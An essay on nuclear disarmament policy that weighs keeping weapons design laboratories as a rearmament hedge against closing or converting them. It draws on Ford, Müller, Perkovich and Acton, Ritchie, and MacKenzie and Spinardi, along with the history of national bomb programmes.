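Ted Gold and Rich Wagner, two consultants to the defence industry, came closest to making a case for laboratories in their own right in 1990. With the Cold War ending, they suggested that the United States keep smaller forces and supplement them with weapons it could build but had not built. It would develop a system, demonstrate that it worked, and then hold it at a chosen distance from deployment, in what they called a "virtual deployment". They thought the research itself would influence rivals, because it "casts a long shadow forward". The scheme has no single rearming time, since planners could move a system closer to deployment or further away as relations changed.

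Gold and Wagner were writing about weapons of every kind, though they noticed that some countries already seemed to run their nuclear research this way. Their argument suits a laboratory better than the other arguments do, because it relies on research results to impress the rival. But they assumed that some forces would remain in service. They also assumed that a country would have demonstrated its potential weapons, and a laboratory that cannot conduct nuclear tests can demonstrate only part of what it knows.

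In its 1993 study for the US Air Force, RAND described a scenario it called "virtual abolition". Under strict international inspection, the major powers would keep a few nuclear weapons to deter attacks on their own territory, and would rebuild the rest within months if someone cheated. This is a hedge for very low numbers of weapons, not for zero, and it would need factories as well as laboratories. The researchers thought that something like it might already be happening in the United States without any agreement.

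Mazarr's 1997 proposal to store weapons as separate components would allow the fastest rearmament, within days or weeks. A laboratory would have little to do in that time, but it would be useful beforehand for checking that the stored explosives, pits and electronics still worked. According to Ford, Mazarr also saw that states would have to be able to rearm at similar speeds, or the fastest would gain "enormous leverage" over the rest.

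The physicist Sidney Drell and the geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz suggested in 2010 that a country unable to build nuclear weapons could ally itself with a former nuclear power that had kept its ability to do so. They considered this "plausible and effective", although they said nobody yet knew whether a world without nuclear weapons could be stable. If they are right, a few countries could keep a hedge on behalf of many, and fewer would want one of their own. But the political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that the mere potential to build weapons would "find no credit abroad". Many people had doubted American promises to defend allies even when the United States had thousands of warheads. Time is also a bigger problem for an ally, which might lose a war in weeks, so a protector with only a laboratory could offer it very little.

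### The argument in steps

Put together, the case for laboratories goes like this:

1. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, so a determined state could always try to break out.
2. The main reward for breaking out is to be the only state with nuclear weapons.
3. Other states could rearm before the violator gained much from that position.
4. A state thinking of cheating would expect them to do so.
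5. Breakout would therefore not pay, as long as the others stayed able to rearm.
6. They could not rearm in time without working weapons designers.
7. States should therefore keep their design laboratories.

All these proposals depend on the claims about reward, timing and expectation. Schell's depends most on the claim that knowledge lasts, because his scheme relies on that knowledge to enforce the agreement. Barnard and colleagues could do without that claim, since the powers in their plan would respond to a seizure by seizing plants. Drell and Jeanloz must also assume that allies would trust a protector that had no weapons yet. Only Gold and Wagner's proposal comes close to depending on the claim about designers, because the others would rely mainly on factories, plants or stored parts to rearm.

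That claim about designers is only partly true. A government in a hurry could copy an old warhead or use a simpler design prepared in advance for easy production. Ford mentions preparing such a design as a way to slow the loss of capability. The government would still want people who could tell whether a substitute material or a new supplier's part would spoil the weapon. Designers would make rearming faster and more certain, but it would still take at least five years if the factory took that long to build.

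Laboratories alone could still be enough if every other state were just as slow to rearm. If every former nuclear power had closed its factories, given up its plutonium and hidden nothing, a cheat would need years to produce a weapon, and its rivals would have years to respond. This would be the 1946 balance with laboratories in place of plants. It would break down if one state had a secret stock of warheads or a civilian industry that separated plutonium, because that state could be armed long before the others.

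### If a bomb has other uses

The weakest step is the claim about the reward. If a state wants the bomb only to be the sole country that has it, it has no reason to build one when it expects others to follow. Ford objects that several countries have acquired or kept nuclear weapons for other reasons. One is fear of a stronger conventional army, and a state with that fear might still prefer a world in which everyone had the bomb to one in which nobody did.

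To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose two governments rate their own security out of ten in three situations. One government has a powerful army, while the other has a weak army and a hostile neighbour.

| | Nobody has nuclear weapons | It alone has them | It has them and so do its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with a strong army | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| State with a weak army | 3 | 9 | 5 |

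If both governments expect their rivals to match them, the strong state would fall from 8 to 5 by breaking out, so it keeps to the agreement. The weak state would rise from 3 to 5, so it still breaks out. The hedge cuts the weak state's gain from 6 points to 2 but does not remove it. Larger or better laboratories in rival states would not change this, because the weak state does not mind much if its rivals rearm.

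Some states want nuclear weapons because they face a stronger rival. Pakistan went ahead with its bomb against India, a much larger neighbour that had tested a nuclear device in 1974. *Learning to Speak Disarmament in the Language of Security* (Ford, 2009) describes Russia as committed to nuclear weapons because of what it sees as its own conventional weakness. Ford thinks Americans find it relatively easy to imagine a world without nuclear weapons because they are so far ahead in other kinds. On this reasoning, the hedge would work best on the states that had the least reason to break out.

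Ford goes further and suspects that the idea of a hedge is incoherent. Anyone who worries about breakout, he says, has already admitted that nuclear weapons do something besides counter other nuclear weapons. This objection is too strong, because one of those other uses is coercing countries without them, and other states remove that use when they rearm. The case for a hedge therefore survives against a state that wants to dominate its rivals but largely fails against one that fears them. Ford himself concludes more mildly that the hedge is "a very incomplete recipe" for deterring breakout and might still do more good than harm. He also worries that it could cause races to rearm in a crisis.

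A hedge also does little against a quick conventional attack. Waltz revived an old Cold War example in which an aggressor seizes Hamburg and stops there. By the time the victim has rebuilt its weapons, it has to decide whether to start a nuclear war over a city it has already lost. Staff at American weapons laboratories told Ford they worried that an attacker would plan to finish its campaign before the victim could rearm. The attacker would have a few weeks if the victim had kept Mazarr's stored components, but years if it had kept only laboratories. A country with a dangerous neighbour might build a bomb in advance rather than accept that risk.

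In his later essay, Schell concedes part of this, agreeing that disarming states would also have to deal with imbalances in conventional forces. He expects the rest of the answer to come from politics, because great powers that had staked their own security on abolition would unite against any state that tried to keep or acquire the bomb, using economic and even military pressure. If that happened, the threat to rearm would matter much less, and so would the laboratories behind it.

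### Designers as detectors

Laboratories might be worth keeping even if they deterred nobody, because inspectors would need people who understand bombs. Barnard and colleagues thought that an agency that only policed the rules would soon know too little to recognise new dangers or new ways of cheating. Their example was uranium enrichment, which in 1946 required enormous plants and huge amounts of electricity. They expected this to continue but warned that it was "not a law of nature". Engineers later developed gas centrifuges, which need far less power and are much easier to hide.

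Another example depended directly on weapons design. The plan allowed nations to use uranium and plutonium that the Authority had "denatured", or mixed with other material to make them unsuitable for bombs. The consultants admitted that a better bomb design might one day make denatured material usable. An inspectorate without bomb designers would be unable to tell when that had happened. They therefore wanted the Authority to do its own research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to find out. They also thought a general ban on studying such weapons would be hard to enforce, and dangerous because nobody would know what was possible.

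Designers would also be useful if inspectors found a hidden weapon. A team taking apart an unfamiliar bomb needs to know how the builders probably arranged the explosives and what might set them off. The United States already uses its weapons laboratories for this, through NNSA's Nuclear Emergency Support Team, whose specialists train to find, identify and disable nuclear devices.

These are good reasons to keep some designers, but they do not justify keeping laboratories on anything like the present scale or having the designers work for national governments. Barnard and colleagues argued that it is far easier to detect a banned activity than to judge whether a permitted one is honest. If each former nuclear power could keep a laboratory, inspectors would have to work out what its staff intended, whereas if all national weapons research were illegal, the laboratory's existence would be a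 violation.

Accusations of cheating would also be more believable from an international laboratory. Countries friendly to Russia would have little reason to trust American designers who accused it of cheating, but they might listen to a mixed staff. But such a laboratory would teach weapons design to people from many countries, and some would later take that knowledge home. The 1946 consultants accepted this because they expected the knowledge to spread anyway, although they would have left the transfer of bomb design to the last stage of their plan.

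### The price of consent

A government might also keep its laboratories because it could not win support for disarmament without them. Ford recalls an NNSA official telling him that plans for better factories made the agency comfortable dismantling more reserve warheads. In February 2007, while preparing for a conference on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as an American envoy, he wondered whether the same reasoning could extend to the last warhead. Nuclear powers with a responsive infrastructure might accept that giving up that warhead would not be "gross negligence".

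The Bush administration began to discuss the idea publicly that spring. Ford had not heard of Schell's version, and he suspects that his conservative colleagues had not read *The Abolition* either. Schell emphasized knowledge, but Ford thought a combination of equipment, materials and trained people, ready to go back into production, would deter a rival. He hoped this would make disarmament "a little less goofy to hawks like me".

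In the United States, those hawks would have a vote on the treaty, which would need the support of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 opponents can block it. A hedge therefore has political value whether or not it would deter anyone. A laboratory that seemed to offer a way back to nuclear weapons might satisfy enough senators even if a rival's generals doubted it, but the treaty would then rest on a hedge that might not work.

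The American record suggests that support for laboratories can help win votes for a treaty but cannot guarantee them. The Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999 despite Clinton's safeguards. In December 2010, after Obama promised money for the weapons complex, it approved New START by 71 votes to 26. But New START left the United States with a large arsenal whatever happened to the laboratories. Under an agreement to go to zero, the country would give up far more than under either treaty, and many senators would probably demand that it keep factories and nuclear material as well as laboratories.

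## The case for closing or converting the laboratories

People who want the laboratories closed accept that a rival might cheat, but they argue that a standing capacity to rearm would make a return to nuclear weapons more likely and leave the former nuclear powers ranked above everyone else. Most of them, like the supporters of a hedge, were writing about virtual arsenals. Their arguments still apply fairly well to a bare laboratory, because they are mainly about institutions and status, which a laboratory would preserve even after the factories were gone.

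### The keepers of a virtual arsenal

Harald Müller, then director of a peace research institute in Frankfurt, made this case in an essay for the volume that Perkovich and Acton edited. He called virtual arsenals "a bad idea" if states treat them as the permanent end point of disarmament.

A government keeps a virtual arsenal because it believes that nuclear war is still possible, and Müller expects the preparations to sustain that belief. He wants the great powers to become a "security community", a group of states among which war has become unthinkable, as it has between France and Germany. Governments that stay ready to rearm within weeks have to keep planning for war with each other. They would also watch how close their rivals were to usable weapons and try to stay slightly ahead, which would erode the trust that disarmament depends on.

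Müller also points out that a virtual arsenal needs staff, and that "these keepers are not disinterested technical experts". He predicts that they would ask for more money, press their governments to hedge faster, and probably favour a return to real weapons. He bases this on how nuclear weapons complexes have behaved in the past.

The physicist Mian, in *Beyond the Security Debate*, expects the same resistance. He borrows from the historian E. P. Thompson, who defined a weapons system to include all the people and organisations that research, choose, justify and sustain it. Mian's example is the test ban. He thinks the Clinton administration created stockpile stewardship partly to placate the weapons complex and partly to preserve an American advantage. In 1999 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told senators that the treaty would lock in a technological position highly favourable to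 the United States. Mian thinks this argument, and a programme that let the laboratories keep designing, left lasting doubts about the treaty. He expects the same kind of bargain, and the same doubts abroad, if the United States ever debates abolition.

The American record supports Müller's prediction about money, since administrations have repeatedly funded laboratories to win votes for arms control. His prediction that the laboratories' keepers would want real weapons back is more of a guess, because no large nuclear power has ever had a laboratory without an arsenal. A director might be content with a permanent hedge, which would pay salaries without requiring the laboratory to produce anything. But the director would still have to defend the budget every year. The easiest way to do that is to say that a rival is getting closer to a bomb, and the government would rely mainly on the laboratory's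 own experts to judge whether this was true.

### Why countries without the bomb object

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries could keep nuclear weapons while they negotiated disarmament, and all the other members promised never to acquire them. If only the former nuclear powers kept weapons laboratories as a hedge, a similar division would remain after disarmament, because they could rearm quickly while other countries would have to start from the beginning.

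Perkovich and Acton take this objection seriously. A virtual arsenal is supposed to preserve some of the deterrent value of real weapons, so countries that want equality are unlikely to accept it as disarmament. Many of them also want to make it harder for the United States to intervene around the world alone or with a few allies, or want Russia and China to be less assertive towards their neighbours. A hedge that a great power could turn into weapons within weeks might leave that power nearly as confident as before.

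*What's Next?*, Perkovich and Acton's reply to critics, sums up how these countries see the matter: "From the perspective of justice, zero is the issue." By Perkovich and Acton's count, the nuclear powers had carried out no more than four of the thirteen steps towards disarmament they agreed to in 2000. They also report a thought experiment by Achilles Zaluar, a Brazilian diplomat, for anyone who doubts that one country's arsenal influences another's plans. He asks readers to imagine that several rival powers in Europe and Asia had nuclear weapons and the United States had none. Much the same reasoning applies to laboratories. It is hard to imagine the Senate approving a treaty that let Russia and China keep their warhead designers and required the United States to dismiss its own.

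Bruno Tertrais, a French analyst, replies that many international institutions are unequal and still work, and that the present treaty arguably gives its members fair rights and duties. That may be true, but abolition would require far more from countries without nuclear weapons than the present treaty does. Perkovich and Acton expect that every state with reactors, enrichment plants, uranium reserves or even ports through which nuclear goods pass would have to accept tighter inspection. If keeping the laboratories made these states less willing to cooperate with inspectors, it could easily do more to help a state cheat than to deter it from cheating.

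Letting every country run a weapons laboratory would also make the rules equal, but it would teach warhead design to dozens of governments. Anyone who wants both equal rules and fewer countries able to design warheads therefore has to favour closing all the laboratories. Former nuclear powers would still be ahead for some time, because their retired designers would know more than anyone in other countries.

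Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025), in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, find that the demand for equal status persists. Seventy-three states have joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which they attribute to impatience with the nuclear powers. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

### Disarmament that is hard to undo

Irreversibility is how expensive, slow and politically difficult it would be to undo disarmament. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted it as a principle in 2000, in one of the thirteen steps towards disarmament, but hardly anyone worked out what it meant. Britain and Norway have paid for research on the question since 2021, according to the University of York.

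In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), Nick Ritchie, a political scientist at York, builds on a 2011 study that treated irreversibility as a spectrum. At one end, a state dismantles its warheads but keeps everything else, including the components. Further along, it gives up its missiles and every means of making warheads. Ritchie extends the spectrum to limits on civilian reactors and fuel plants, then to limits on major conventional weapons, and finally to a change in how a society thinks about military power. He does not claim that disarmament has to go that far. He distinguishes "total" irreversibility, which no state can reach, from "adequate" irreversibility, which would satisfy other states.

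Ritchie argues that a weapons complex lasts only while people maintain the links between its materials, skills, institutions, and shared ideas about what the weapons are for. In what he calls weak decline, the links break but the parts survive, and a government can reconnect them fairly easily. In strong decline, the parts themselves have decayed. The plants are gone, the skilled people have died or forgotten their skills, and nobody remembers why the work mattered. Closing only the factories would leave a state in weak decline, because an open laboratory would preserve the skills, an institution, and a group of people who believed in the work.

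In the 1990s the United States nearly lost part of its nuclear weapons complex without deciding to. Senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Pentagon neglected its main nuclear advisory post, and officers stopped seeing nuclear work as a good career. In 1994 the Y-12 plant stopped processing uranium parts because of safety violations, and it did not resume until the late 1990s. Congress ordered a commission on maintaining nuclear expertise in 1996, and further reviews followed in 1997 and 1999. The government then spent heavily on stockpile stewardship, which Ritchie, following two other researchers, describes as repairing a system that was starting to break down.

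He concludes that a disarmed state would struggle to keep a complex ready for use, since the United States found this difficult even with thousands of warheads and strong reasons to maintain its complex. This weakens the case for a hedge, but it also weakens the case for closing one, because a hedge that decays by itself does not remain a threat for long. The American recovery is better evidence for closure, because the decline stopped as a result of the laboratories having stayed open, which gave the government institutions to fund.

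### What the treaty texts require

Supporters of abolition have written two texts that would bind laboratories in some way. One, the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, is a draft by lawyers, scientists and campaigners that Malaysia and Costa Rica submitted to the United Nations General Assembly in 2007. It has no legal force. Ritchie quotes a definition under which disarming includes steps to "dismantle and irreversibly disable the warhead and its components". He places this near the weaker end of his spectrum. A state could meet that definition while still employing its weapons designers, so any limit on laboratories would have to come from other clauses.

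The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries voted to adopt in 2017, took effect in 2021. It forbids members to develop, test, make or possess nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state that joined would have to end its whole weapons programme irreversibly, which includes the "elimination or irreversible conversion of all nuclear weapons-related facilities". A design laboratory is surely one of these facilities, so on a plain reading the treaty forbids members to keep one as a hedge.

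The treaty does not define its key terms. "Related" could cover only Los Alamos, or also a university department that trains its recruits. "Conversion" could mean removing equipment, changing the work, or moving the laboratory to another ministry. Engineers can make a factory's conversion hard to reverse by cutting up machines and filling rooms with concrete, but it is less clear what they would do to a building full of computers. The ban on developing weapons does not mention research, and the treaty reaffirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear research. Each disarming state would negotiate a detailed plan with an international authority, so the meaning of "conversion" would depend on who negotiated for the authority.

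The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 deals with a similar problem by limiting quantity. A member may make the most dangerous agents for research, medicine or protection, provided it never holds more than one tonne in total. Warhead design can't be limited this way because its product is a set of calculations. Perkovich and colleagues add that the 2017 treaty has no means of enforcement, so even a clear definition would depend on states' willingness to act on it.

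### How a laboratory could close

No large nuclear power has closed its design laboratories. South Africa is the nearest case, but its programme was much smaller. Still, the proposals for closing or converting laboratories are specific enough to show which steps would be easy and which would not.

Negotiators would first have to decide which research to ban. A list of banned activities would be easier to apply than a ban based on purpose, because a physicist firing a laser at a fusion target does much the same thing for energy as for weapons. The list could include compressing plutonium with explosives, doing hydrodynamic experiments on warhead shapes, and running the computer codes that simulate a warhead. The agreement could make exceptions for jobs that need bomb designers, such as dismantling the last warheads, and require foreign colleagues to take part in that work.

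Perkovich and Acton suggest reducing the staff before the last warhead is dismantled. For some years, the nuclear powers would hire nobody new and keep only enough people to make sure that the remaining weapons were safe. If the youngest designers are 30 and all of them work until 65, a laboratory that hires until the last warhead is dismantled leaves behind people who could return to work at any time in the next 35 years. Stopping hiring ten years earlier would shorten this period to 25 years, because the youngest designers would be 40 when the last warhead was dismantled.

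Outsiders can partly check a hiring freeze through payrolls, recruitment and the ages of the people inspectors meet. But a shrinking and ageing group would have to look after the last weapons, at a time when a mistake could discredit the whole disarmament process. No power would want to start its freeze before its rivals, because the last to stop hiring would have the youngest designers.

The staff would need other work, and governments have some experience of providing it. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States worried that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. As Ritchie describes, it helped to set up science centres in Moscow and Kyiv that funded civilian projects by former weapons scientists and engineers. In 1998 it agreed with Russia to bring commercial business to the closed nuclear cities. Ritchie judges that the most successful of these programmes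 were those that destroyed weapons or removed nuclear material. The programmes also had a narrower aim than closing laboratories. Russia kept its laboratories at Sarov and Snezhinsk, so the programmes mostly helped people whom a shrinking complex no longer needed. They show that a government can pay weapons scientists to do other work, but not that it can convert a whole laboratory.

Many designers would move to civilian research after the laboratories closed, so inspectors could monitor what former staff published, as Perkovich and Acton suggest. A designer who suddenly stopped publishing might have returned to weapons work, or might be ill. Machinists and other production workers publish nothing, so closer monitoring might be the only way to check on them, though it would intrude on their privacy.

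Perkovich and colleagues repeat the economist Thomas Schelling's question of whether a political party in a disarmed country would be free to campaign for rearmament. Banning such a campaign would violate basic rights, but if the party did well in the polls, other countries might start looking for their own former designers.

Another safeguard would be people inside a secret programme who were willing to report it. Perkovich and Acton discuss making it an international crime to help spread nuclear weapons, and laws in every state requiring citizens to report violations to an international body. The Model Convention would also give those who reported violations a right to protection. The case of Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, shows why they would need it. After he gave photographs of the centre to a British newspaper in 1986, Israeli agents abducted him,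 and he spent 18 years in prison.

Müller thinks that giving private informants and campaign groups a formal role in the inspection system would do more harm than good. He says China and Russia would not accept it, and the dispute could wreck the cooperation between great powers that disarmament needs. His objection shows a weakness of whistle-blowing, which is likely to work best in open societies, where a secret laboratory would be hardest to run anyway.

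Closing the laboratories could make some of this easier by reducing secrecy. Mian argues that much of what governments now classify is secret because their armed forces might use the weapons, and that a disarmed state could release a good deal of it. He asks why the mass, shape and composition of the nuclear material in a warhead should remain secret. Inspectors who knew these details could more easily confirm that an object was a real warhead before watching technicians take it apart. The same details could also help someone build a warhead, so states would have to choose carefully what to publish.

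### A plan for eight American sites

In April 2009, the month President Obama called for a world without nuclear weapons, six American citizens' groups, including the Natural Resources Defense Council, published the most detailed proposal for shrinking a weapons complex. The Nuclear Weapons Complex Consolidation Policy Network's *Transforming the U.S. Strategic Posture and Weapons Complex* (2009) proposed cutting the American stockpile to 500 warheads and the number of weapons sites from eight to three by 2025. Its lead author, Robert Civiak, had examined the weapons budget for the White House.

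| Site | Weapons work in 2009 | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore | Design of nuclear parts; research on plutonium and explosives | Leaves weapons work by 2012 |
| Nevada Test Site | Readiness for underground tests; hydrodynamic experiments | Leaves weapons work by 2012 |
| Kansas City | Non-nuclear parts | Ends weapons work by 2015 |
| Savannah River | Tritium extraction and loading | Ends weapons work by 2020 |
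| Y-12 | Production and dismantling of second stages | Ends weapons work by 2025 |
| Los Alamos | Design of nuclear parts; pit production | Cuts weapons research, puts pit production on cold standby, replaces tritium in remaining warheads |
| Sandia | Design of non-nuclear parts | Ends weapons work in California, cuts research in New Mexico, makes more kinds of spare part |
| Pantex | Assembly and dismantling; pit storage | Dismantles more warheads, stores more pits, takes over explosives research from Los Alamos |

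This order is the reverse of what the government chose in the early 1990s, when it protected the laboratories rather than the factories. The groups would have ended weapons work at one of the two nuclear design laboratories and at the test site within three years, but not at the last factory until 2025. They could do this because they also wanted to freeze the existing designs. A laboratory that may not change warheads still needs people to inspect them and certify replacement parts, but it needs much less of the research that leads to new warheads. The groups called this approach "curatorship", as distinct from stewardship.

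The plan relied more on conversion than on demolition, since Livermore and Nevada would have moved to other work. It would also have weakened technical review, because Livermore and Los Alamos check each other's judgements about warheads. Once Livermore left weapons work, nobody outside Los Alamos would have had the same experience of designing the nuclear parts.

The groups proposed a small arsenal, which they wanted to keep until no other country had nuclear weapons. Their plan would have left the United States with two laboratories, an assembly plant and an idle pit line, which together would have provided a fair capacity to increase weapons production quickly. Eliminating the remaining weapons would have required another plan. The government did not follow the groups' proposal. All eight sites still do weapons work, and Livermore is designing the W87-1 warhead.

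### Closing in stages

Perkovich and Acton think some hedging is unavoidable, so they would accept virtual arsenals for a limited period, as one more stage of disarmament, like the earlier cut from thousands of weapons to hundreds. Other countries might tolerate a temporary hedge that they would reject if it were permanent.

To prepare for this, they want the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have their weapons establishments model which capabilities would make them most secure after disarmament, and how inspectors could confirm that nobody was making real weapons. The American studies they knew of looked mainly at what suited the United States. They propose that rivals do the modelling together and find out "what sorts of reconstitution capabilities states would find tolerable in each other". Countries without nuclear weapons would encourage this joint work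 by publicly counting it as a step towards disarmament.

Such an exercise could produce useful surprises. The American side might learn, for example, that Russia would accept 500 designers at Los Alamos but not an idle pit production line, or that China cared more about missiles than about either. But Perkovich and Acton would give the job to the weapons establishments, which Müller distrusts. A laboratory that models how much of its own capacity the country needs is unlikely to conclude that it should close, so someone else would have to check its assumptions.

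Müller is closer to this staged view than his criticism suggests. He would consider a virtual arsenal as a temporary stage if states had a "clear and unambiguous plan" for getting rid of it. That condition is hard to reconcile with his argument that nobody today can sensibly plan the last steps, because each stage of disarmament changes what is possible at the next. His example is a 1986 agreement that let foreign observers watch Soviet military exercises, which no expert expected to lead to German unification. He suggests that permanent expert groups revise draft texts as conditions change. This would keep the planning realistic, but a government could use each revision to postpone the closing date. The United States has kept its reserve of stored warheads through thirty years of plans to replace it, so a temporary hedge with no fixed end could easily become permanent.

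Perkovich is less hopeful now than he was in 2009. With Yoshida and Nishida, he writes that Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Chinese and North Korean build-ups, American modernisation and the lack of arms control between India and Pakistan have taken abolition off the agenda of the most powerful states. The three recommend that the nuclear powers first make their competition safer and give up the ability to destroy far more than deterrence requires. They find it very hard to imagine any leader risking a career on disarmament until there is a reliable way to enforce international law against the strongest states.

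If they are right, closing the laboratories would have to come late. A government that did not trust others to stop a cheat would want to keep its weapons designers, whatever treaties it had signed. Müller sets a similar condition, expecting abolition to work only if the great powers first treat each other as equals and give up the unilateral use of force. Neither condition was met in 2009, and both are further from being met now.

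### Knowledge that stays in people

Many people object that closing a laboratory achieves little because its staff still know how to design a bomb. Ford makes this objection in the New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, arguing that disarmament can never be irreversible because a country that built nuclear weapons from nothing could do it again, and "it would be vastly easier that second time". In his view, "irreversible" is an absolute term, so it cannot describe a change that is only more or less difficult, slow and expensive to undo.

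Ford is right that no process can guarantee that a determined state will never rearm. Ritchie largely agrees, treating irreversibility as an ideal that states can approach without reaching. But the degree of irreversibility is what matters in practice. A rival that needs ten years to rearm gives other states far more time to respond than one that needs ten months, even if neither has disarmed irreversibly.

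Verification has a similar limit. Perkovich and Acton compare the search for hidden documents with the case of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer whose smuggling network sold a bomb design. Nobody can establish how many copies of that design exist, and inspectors could not prove that a retired physicist had forgotten anything. They could, however, establish that a laboratory no longer operated, because a working design team needs salaries, experiments and training for recruits. Hydrodynamic experiments also need firing sites and large X-ray machines.

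A dozen former designers who met in private and ran old codes on ordinary computers would be much harder to find, and they might preserve a known design for years. But they would have trouble training successors or checking new calculations against experiments, and they could not build anything without a factory. An open laboratory could legally train successors and check calculations against experiments, so closing it would remove most of the capability even if inspectors missed the group.

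How useful the remaining knowledge is depends on how fast it fades. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists who interviewed weapons designers, argue that much of the skill is tacit. If so, Ford's objection is strongest in the first decades after closure, while the last designers can still work, and weakens as they die.

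## How long weapons design skill lasts without weapons to build

A laboratory is useful as a hedge only if its staff can still design warheads when there are none left to maintain, and closing it achieves something only if they then lose that ability. The dispute is about how fast skill fades in an open laboratory and how much faster it fades after closure. Neither situation has a direct precedent, so the evidence comes from designers' own accounts, the history of other countries' bombs, and American attempts to restart work that had stopped. The answers differ considerably between simple bombs and advanced warheads.

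### What designers could not write down

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if design work stopped and nobody trained successors, the world would have partly uninvented nuclear weapons. People can put explicit knowledge into words, equations or computer files, and an archive can preserve it for centuries. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is something people learn by doing and usually can't explain. It decays without practice and is lost when the last person who has it dies. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought weapons designers' tacit knowledge might vanish after a gap of about two generations. A later generation could recreate it, perhaps with as much trouble as the first time.

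MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, a 1996 collection of essays, draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and Livermore. A new designer with a good background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Newcomers learned beside older designers, who had a feel for which parts of a computer code to trust. The codes had up to a million lines, yet one interviewee said they accounted for 95 per cent of what happened in an explosion at best, and sometimes only half. Designers were pleased if a weapon's yield came within 25 per cent of the prediction. One designer tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

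Manufacturing also depended on judgement. In the late 1980s, for each type of warhead, factories sent Livermore 150 to 200 reports a month about parts with nicks or scratches, and designers decided which flaws mattered. Production workers filled gaps in the specifications from experience, so a later factory with the same documents might not make the same object.

The interviewees had a motive to exaggerate the role of tacit knowledge, since many opposed a test ban and were defending their own profession. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny that role, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to claim that the codes were enough.

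### Countries that tried to copy a bomb

The early Soviet bomb program is evidence, independent of the designers' word, that explicit knowledge alone does not make a bomb easy to copy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, said they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

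Britain began its bomb program with more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos and who wrote a manual from memory. In 1944 its planners expected an atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By 1952 Britain had more than 5,000 people on this work, over 1,000 of them on weapons alone, and the bomb they tested was no longer a copy of the Los Alamos design.

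| Country | Programme began | First test | Years taken | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier programme to learn from |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Very little, though Soviet engineers helped with plants |

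These times are only a rough guide to how hard design is, because each country also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, which usually took far more people and money. The first test in each of these countries succeeded, even where nobody had learned from an experienced designer. A lack of tacit knowledge seems to have made the work slower and more expensive without stopping it.

Iraq better illustrates how a lack of skill can hold back a weapons programme. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it bought specialised equipment and computer programs from abroad, and its scientists produced at least five designs. Inspectors later found that none had become a practical weapon, and analysts blamed a shortage of skilled people. But this was not Iraq's only problem, since an Israeli air raid had destroyed one of its reactors in 1981.

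### Three physicists and a paper bomb

The best evidence on the other side comes from the Nth Country Experiment, a secret project that Livermore ran in the 1960s, which Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes. The laboratory recruited three young physicists with doctorates to find out whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified sources. Within about three years they had one that the laboratory's experts thought would work.

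This is strong evidence that a simple bomb can still be designed from published sources. But the physicists never had to build anything. When they wanted an experiment, they described it in writing and experienced designers told them the probable result. A real country would have had to make the parts, run the experiments and work out why some failed. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that this kind of practical engineering caused most programmes their worst problems.

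Their conclusion is compatible with the Livermore result. Anyone rebuilding a bomb would know that it can work, which the scientists of 1942 did not, and could learn some of the necessary skills in the nuclear power industry or from conventional explosives. A crude weapon might also need less skill than any known programme has used. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with stolen nuclear material could make one with ordinary equipment. He later co-authored a more cautious assessment, which emphasised how much practical experience such a group would need.

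### Crude bombs and advanced warheads

Most of the designers in the study had worked on compact warheads with a very small margin, M. They called this being "near the cliff", because a small change in a part or in the temperature could stop the first stage from setting off the second. Judgement matters a great deal for these designs because the uncertainty, U, has to be kept very low. A large, heavy bomb can have a much bigger margin, so it can tolerate larger errors by its designers.

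Skill in designing crude weapons will probably last indefinitely, or at least any country with good physicists could probably recover it within a few years. A laboratory makes little difference to it. Skill in designing advanced weapons is lost faster and depends much more on an institution that trains people.

The kind of weapon a disarmed state would need depends on what it wanted to threaten. Ford suggests that a small number of simple weapons might be enough to threaten cities, while attacking a rival's missiles or buried factories would take accurate missiles with small warheads. A heavy bomb also needs an aircraft to deliver it, and a rival with good air defences might stop that aircraft. If the aim is only to keep a state that cheats from being the only one with nuclear weapons, crude bombs might do, and a rearming state could manage without most of the expertise at Los Alamos.

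### Relearning to make pits and Fogbank

The closure of Rocky Flats in 1989 interrupted production of the W88, a warhead for Trident submarine missiles. The government later needed more W88 pits to replace those that technicians removed for inspection, and it asked Los Alamos to make them. The laboratory had to develop partly new methods of machining, welding and inspection, and it delivered its first new pit in 2003.

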